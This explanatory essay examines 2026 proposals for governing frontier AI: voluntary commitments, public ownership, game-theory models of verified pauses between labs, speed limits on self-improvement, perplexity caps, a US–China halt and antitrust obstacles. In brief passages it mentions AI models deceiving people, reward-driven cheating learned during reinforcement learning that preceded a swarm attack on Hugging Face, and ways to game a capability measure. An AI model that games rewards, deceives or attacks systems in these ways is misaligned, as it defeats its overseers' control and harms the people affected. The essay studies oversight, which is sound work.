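Six days after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Trump and the leaders of the main AI companies signed an agreement that transfers no power to the public. The agreement is called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and the companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

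In a self-regulation accord, leading tech companies agreed to set up robust internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to check that the controls work, and have a board committee review the auditor's reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the accord's statement that it "may make sense to codify these steps" later. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (Hürriyet Daily News) notes that it is not legally enforceable. He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the whole effort.

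Görgen's main criticism is that no public authority receives the auditors' reports or can punish a company for a bad one. This matters more at some companies than at others. At Anthropic, the report would go to a board where a trust with no financial stake chooses most of the directors. At Meta, it would go to directors who owe their seats to Mark Zuckerberg, because he holds most of the votes. When a founder controls the company, he can learn of a danger from an audit, but the audit doesn't give anyone else the power to act on it.

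Private reports also do little to reduce the pressure to compete. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back only if each can quickly notice when the other stops. A lab that never sees its rivals' audits can't tell whether they are keeping the agreement, so it still has the same reason to hurry. Publishing the auditors' conclusions would help, even without penalties.

The commitment may still do some good. It covers Meta and xAI, which have no mission or trust, and a company that hires auditors now will find it easier to comply with a later law. Amodei signed it, although he had asked for much more in June. At the White House, he said the way to address the risks was "still under discussion".

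### The case for public ownership

A regulator can forbid things, but it can't easily make a company spend more on alignment or drop a profitable line of research, as an owner can. In May 2026 Taimur Baig, the chief economist of the Singaporean bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, a former economist at the International Monetary Fund, argued that governments should consider nationalising parts of the AI industry. *Who should own AI?* (Khanna, 2026) sets out their case before disagreeing with it.

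Baig and Annett compare AI to nuclear technology, which states control tightly because it can destroy cities as well as supply electricity. They worry that the few firms building the most capable systems will turn economic power into political power. They also think the public has earned a share of the profits, because it paid for much of the early research and produced the training data.

Khanna answers that uranium is a physical substance that guards can fence in and inspectors can count, whereas AI is code and knowledge that has already spread to millions of laptops. This is a good objection to nationalising AI in general, but it is weaker for frontier models, which need huge data centres and chips from a handful of suppliers. Khanna accepts that the comparison with uranium works best there. He would still prefer the state to act as a referee, since bureaucracies reward caution over experiment.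 Nationalised labs might build safer AI, he says, but it would very likely arrive later and be less capable. Anyone who accepts the argument from loss of control would consider the added safety worth the delay and the lost capability.

Adam Thierer makes a broader case against government control in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He distinguishes "hard" nationalisation, in which the state owns the company outright, from "soft" forms such as buying shares or taking part of the profits. He argues that both replace the market's trial and error with officials' decisions about which firms and methods deserve support. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation, which could meet Baig and Annett's demand for a share of the profits without giving the state control of the labs.

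Soft nationalisation has supporters in both parties. Sanders wants the public to own half of each large AI company. In June he introduced a bill to create a public investment fund, paid for by a one-time tax on the largest companies' stock. Thierer cites reports that senior Trump administration officials have held early talks with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic about taking shares or part of the profits.

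These plans would do more to share wealth than to improve safety. A government that owned half of every American lab would care less about which one won, and if its shares carried votes, it could tell them all to slow down. But it would also lose money whenever they slowed down. The OpenAI Foundation has the same conflict of interest. A government that both owned and regulated the labs would have a worse conflict, because nobody above it could step in.

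### Whether the race would move to the state

Gan's model gives a rough idea of how public ownership would affect the pressure to race. In the model, a developer accepts a month's delay only if it reduces the danger enough, and the larger the reduction required, the stronger the pressure to race. If three American labs were racing one another and a Chinese lab, then with Gan's numbers each would need the delay to cut the accumulated hazard by about 12%.

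| Who is racing | Value of winning | Cut in hazard needed to accept a month's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Three American labs and one Chinese lab | 0.5 | 12.25% |
| One American owner and one Chinese lab | 0.5 | 4.25% |
| The same two | 1 | 8% |
| The same two | 1.57 | 12.25% |

If the US government owned all three American labs and valued winning no more than a company does, the requirement would fall to about 4%. But a government may value winning more, because it also cares about military power. If it values winning about three times as much, the pressure returns to its original level. Any value above 1 means the loser is worse off than with nothing, which is close to how Bessent describes a Chinese lead. Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

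So public ownership would probably weaken the race under a government that saw AI mainly as an industry, and could strengthen it under one that saw AI mainly as a weapon. Gan built the model for companies, and its discount rate and odds may not suit states, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on the exact figures. A regulator is less likely to strengthen the race because it doesn't have to win it, though it still answers to a government that may want to win.

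Public ownership would not make training methods more reliable, so a nationalised lab would be safer only if the government were more willing to wait than the previous owners were.

### When the government objects to a company's limits

In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government responded by adding the company to a national security blacklist, which Quartz reported in June was due to take effect later in the year. This reversed the roles in most arguments for public control, in which the company wants to do something dangerous and the government wants to prevent it.

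A democratic argument for the government's side is that voters choose the president and Congress but not Anthropic's directors, so a country gives up some public control when its suppliers decide how its armed forces may fight. But the government's position also raises the main fear about concentrated power. Soldiers can refuse an unlawful order to fire on citizens, while a fully autonomous weapon might not, so the limit this private company was defending protects the public from the state.

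The government had this leverage without owning any of Anthropic or having the power to license its models. Ownership would have given it more leverage, because it could have replaced the managers who refused. A licensing department could also delay a charter until a company dropped a restriction that officials disliked, even if the law mentioned only safety.

In a second dispute in June 2026, the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Claude Fable 5 soon after Anthropic put it on general sale. The administration could do this even though the United States had no law that let it block an unsafe model. Kahn describes a Financial Times report that the restriction was one reason the British government began to assess the effects of losing access to American frontier models.

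Restricting foreigners' access does little about misalignment, because the model is just as hard to control when Americans use it. Such restrictions may also add to the competition. Britain has a £500 million fund for domestic AI, and the episode gave it and other allies another reason to want an alternative to American models.

To guard against this kind of misuse, Anthropic's framework would require the agency to treat equally capable models alike and bar it from penalising a developer for anything unrelated to its models' risks or test results. A company that thought the agency had penalised it on such grounds could ask a court for a quick review. The rule would not have prevented the blacklisting, which didn't come from such an agency, but it would stop a new licensing power from becoming another way to punish a company.

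Amodei also proposes laws that bind the government as a user of AI. They would ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and require an "off switch" for such weapons, which judges or a legal review panel might control. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government would have a right to AI advice at least as good as the government's own. Congress, rather than companies through their terms of service, would then decide what the armed forces may do with AI at home. The limits would still apply if Anthropic changed its mind or the military bought from a supplier more willing to allow such uses.

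## Agreements among rivals to slow down

Rival labs could agree to slow down together while staying separate. Unlike a national law, such an agreement could cover labs in more than one country, and unlike a merger, it would keep competitors who watch one another. But a lab that secretly carried on could gain a great deal, so each would need some assurance that the others were slowing down too.

### What keeps two labs to a promise

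Suppose two labs each decide whether to pause or keep advancing. The table shows what one lab gets for each combination of choices. The numbers are only illustrative and come from Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which applies them to two countries.

| | The rival pauses | The rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| The lab pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| The lab advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Surviving is worth 1 to each lab, and controlling the technology is worth another 4, which the labs split equally if they make the same choice. Advancing reduces a lab's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. So each lab's expected payoff is 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause and 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 if both advance.

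This is another prisoner's dilemma, in which both labs advance and get 1.0 each instead of the 2.5 they would get if both paused. Promising to pause doesn't change these payoffs.

Verification does change these incentives if the labs act on what they find. Suppose a lab restarts its own work when it catches its rival advancing in secret, and both then get 1.0. If the chance of catching a cheat in time is *q*, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*q* on average. This is less than the 2.5 from keeping the agreement once *q* is more than about 32%, so inspectors can miss most violations and still deter cheating. The threat to restart is believable because a lab that kept waiting would get only 0.6 instead of 1.0.

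With penalties, inspectors can deter cheating while catching fewer cheats. If a cheat also faced a penalty of 1.3 when caught, inspectors would need to catch only 20% of cheats. If they caught every cheat, any penalty above 0.7 would be enough, even if the rival never restarted.

A 32% chance of detection deters only labs that calculate correctly. A lab that cheated anyway would get away with it 68% of the time, and lowering that to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring. Each lab must also lose less from monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. Even with good inspectors, a lab that expects its rival to cheat does better by cheating too, so the two could still end up racing.

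The labs must also believe that racing is dangerous. In the game that Fernández Domingos and Han studied, two players who always skip precautions earn 68 each if neither loses everything in a setback, while two who always take precautions earn 59 each. Skipping precautions is therefore better for both players unless the risk of a setback is above about 13%. Below that level, they have no reason to agree to take precautions.

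### From a verifiable pause to embedded evaluators

In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute published an essay on recursive self-improvement that raised the idea of a joint pause. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes Anthropic as expecting to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". Anthropic wanted well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check one another. The labs would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides.

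In the essay, Anthropic predicted its own behaviour but did not commit itself or anyone else to it. The essay argued that one company pausing alone would only change which company was ahead. In 2023, tens of thousands of people had signed an open letter asking every lab to stop for six months, but none did.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July petition by lab employees calling for an international framework, had 1,386 signatures in the version that Fudenberg and Koh cite. Employees can't commit their employers, so the petition didn't bind any lab.

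Amodei took up the phrase in September. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. Without that research, he fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet.

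Only one of Amodei's three steps included a commitment, Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. They check whether the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic had begun working with the evaluators by late November. The other two steps were joint limits among labs in democracies and coordination with authoritarian governments, neither of which Anthropic can deliver alone.

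Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but concludes that they will not have the access Altman promised. In the two-lab game, such evaluators raise the chance of catching a lab that cheats, but only if they can tell rivals or the public what they find.

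### A speed limit on self-improvement

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law with five elements. Three of them (risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators) build on Anthropic's earlier proposals. The other two are a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and a way to pace the whole industry.

Under the speed limit, a lab would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. If the new model would double the lab's research speed, the lab would do 90 days' worth of research during a 90-day wait instead of 180.

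*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much such a rule would delay two milestones. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Gan's racing scenario.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
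| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are middle estimates from a very uncertain model. The second row also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement, however small. If it covered only "significantly" better models, a lab might avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps.

Nobody has to follow the 60-to-90-day rule yet. Anthropic has agreed to try a 14-day wait and to delay one pretraining run by six weeks. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) These are small exceptions to Anthropic's reluctance to slow down alone, and it can end the trial at any time. Lifland expects the six-week delay to hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues during it.

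Amodei would pace the industry by blocking the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that labs spend on AI research. A cap doesn't require judging whether a particular model is safe, and experts can't yet measure risk well enough to avoid disputes over that.

### Perplexity as a shared limit

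In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Labs could loosen the limits as safety methods improved, but they would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal doesn't set a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or include a penalty. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, but this does not yet stop OpenAI from training any particular model.

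One proposal is to measure progress by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Suppose a model gives the next two words of a text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Their product is 1/16, and the square root of that, a kind of average, is 1/4. Perplexity is 1 divided by this average, so it is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

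If the labs had set a perplexity limit of 3, they could train the first model, but could train the second only after passing an agreed test, such as showing that people could still monitor it. In practice, researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, instead.

Pachocki (2026) had argued for this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He also published OpenAI's own figures, although they show competitors where the company stands. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many other tests have become obsolete.

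Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December with Anthropic's figures and his objections to using loss as a limit. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Loss can therefore miss differences in capability. Lorica reports that two of OpenAI's older models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. Lorica also writes that Anthropic sees two problems with limiting pretraining. Labs would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, and they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

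A limit on pretraining alone could shift effort to reinforcement learning, and this shift is the most serious problem for safety. The cheating that preceded the Hugging Face attack grew during reinforcement learning, which OpenAI found had rewarded it.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) adds that labs could game the measure. For example, a lab could train a capable model never to use the letter Z. The model would give words containing that letter a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. Auditors would easily catch this trick but might miss subtler ones.

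Larsen and his co-authors share the worry that labs would keep finding better training methods while they waited. If a lab later broke the agreement, or someone stole the methods, AI could quickly become as advanced as it would have been without the agreement. They still think a limit would help if an independent body judged compliance, and they would like it to cover research on training methods too.

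### Why a slowdown in one country may be too short

Lifland's main criticism is that Amodei seems to expect a slowdown within the United States to make the risk very small. Lifland thinks reducing the risk that much would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months after the United States paused. In Gan's example, catching up takes 12 months, because a follower that learns mostly from the leader slows down when the leader stops producing anything new. Both periods are shorter than two years, the most Amodei hopes for.

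Gan also finds that domestic rules can backfire if a foreign rival keeps racing. One such rule, much like Amodei's waiting period, lowers the risk from the leading country's own AI but raises the risk for the world. The rule slows the leader most near the end of the race, when models are most capable and the follower can catch up.

In Gan's simulation, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. It falls to 29% if the leader pauses alone for a year and to 27% if both pause for a year. The rival's cooperation helps mainly by allowing a longer pause, and if both countries pause for two years, the chance falls to 7%. These figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country safely completes its most advanced AI. If the other country's development remains dangerous until it finishes too, the chance is 79% even with the two-year pause.

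Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. Under his plan, if China were determined to race anyway, American labs would resume research as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable.

### A halt led by the United States and China

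Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an agreement that could last for decades. The United States and China would lead it through an executive council and bring in as many other countries as possible. They think that if the rest of the world did not join, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The agreement would ban new training runs using more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Anthropic's framework for American law. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The ban would be strict even by the standards of 2025, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released that year, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

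To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. They would search for existing chips using sales records, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common AI chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. By a rough calculation, they would take at least two years to reach the banned level of training but only a week or two to reach the monitored level. Inspectors would have physical access to larger clusters, at least until engineers had developed tamper-resistant monitoring on the chips.

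Limits on chips would not be enough, because better methods have cut the computing needed for a given ability by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without approval. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable or makes the agreement harder to verify. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, so governments could check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. Work on specialised AI, such as self-driving cars, could continue.

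Countries that broke the rules or stayed outside the agreement would face export controls and sanctions, and as a last resort members could disrupt those countries' projects. The halt would end only when alignment research had a years-long record of success and governments had dealt with other dangers, such as the concentration of power.

A register of chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because perhaps one to ten people at a private company could come to control a superintelligence. They accept that their plan would give up the American lead and might expose secrets to inspectors.

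Their design also depends on stopping early. Scher and colleagues say that if labs have already trained models that can do much of AI research, governments must control how people use those models as well as what labs train, which would be more intrusive. OpenAI's agents already do much of the work of troubleshooting research problems, so an agreement signed now might need those extra controls.

A halt also becomes harder to police the longer it lasts. In Gan's example, computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that secretly restarted at the beginning could catch the paused leader in 12 months, but one that restarted two years later could do so in only 5.7. The leader then has less time to respond, and inspectors must work harder to deter cheating. After about 19 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends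 the agreement to almost 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. By this calculation, the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's plan would need much cheaper monitoring or a cap on new computing power.

Scher and colleagues' limit on chips outside monitored sites would help, since a cheating country could not easily use new chips in secret. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes a related argument for checks built into hardware. A country could still break the agreement suddenly, but it would gain less if the checks had kept it from building a large lead beforehand.

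### What governments have signed or asked for

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so even full compliance would leave most of the AI race unaffected.

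UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further two weeks later, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He wanted countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, but his appeal does not oblige any country to negotiate.

In its essay *the limits of a coalition of democracies*, the Toda Peace Institute also proposes that the United Nations General Assembly work on verification before the next major leap in capability, and that an international body have authority to restrict the most dangerous systems. Amodei's November essay mentions a much smaller step, a hotline that the White House set up with China for reporting incidents. The hotline could help stop an accident from becoming a crisis, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

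### Antitrust law

American labs might break the law by agreeing to pause. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they usually condemn agreements to limit output, whatever the reasons for them. Felstead explains that a joint pause would look like an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or sell products.

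The features that make a pause reliable also increase the legal risk. A lab that stops on its own is fairly safe legally because it has made no agreement, but its rivals can carry on. Binding promises, inspections and penalties would help prove in court that an agreement existed. Labs could instead sign separate contracts with one auditor, who would tell them when to stop. Felstead thinks this would be easier to defend, though it would still work much like a joint restraint.

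A safety defence might fail too. The Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competing on price would endanger the public, reasoning that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A company that lost such a case could owe three times the damages.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the suit treats the company leaders' public support for slowing down as an illegal agreement. According to Felstead, the subscribers would need to show an actual agreement, not just similar opinions. Even a weak case could make company lawyers wary of the detailed talks needed to agree on a slowdown.

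Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not have to wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Felstead also opposes a general exemption, since companies could use it to hide ordinary collusion. He thinks the cleanest solution is a law that requires labs to stop at set thresholds, because labs that stop to comply with a law are not conspiring.

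### Distrust of China and the fear of a frozen ranking

American officials who say that China will not pause also doubt that it would keep an agreement. Good verification could reduce this doubt, but inspectors able to check a data centre thoroughly might also learn military or commercial secrets. Gan's model includes the money spent on monitoring but not this loss of security, so it probably understates how difficult an agreement would be.

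Amodei wants to negotiate with China while keeping export controls on chips. In Gan's model, this makes sense for the United States because a follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. But the controls also give China a reason to refuse, because it would be promising to stop while behind, and having fewer chips would make it easier to hold China to the agreement.

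Smaller labs have a similar reason to be suspicious. In September, Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". This reassures the leaders, but it can sound to everyone else like a plan to keep them behind.

How much a slowdown protects the leaders depends on its form. A fixed limit on perplexity would let other labs catch up while the leader waited at the limit. A waiting period for every lab's new models would leave the order roughly unchanged. Scher and colleagues' halt could protect established companies most, because they could keep selling models trained before it, while a newcomer could not legally use more than 10²⁴ operations to train an equally capable one. Governments could reduce this advantage by requiring the established companies to license those models to competitors.
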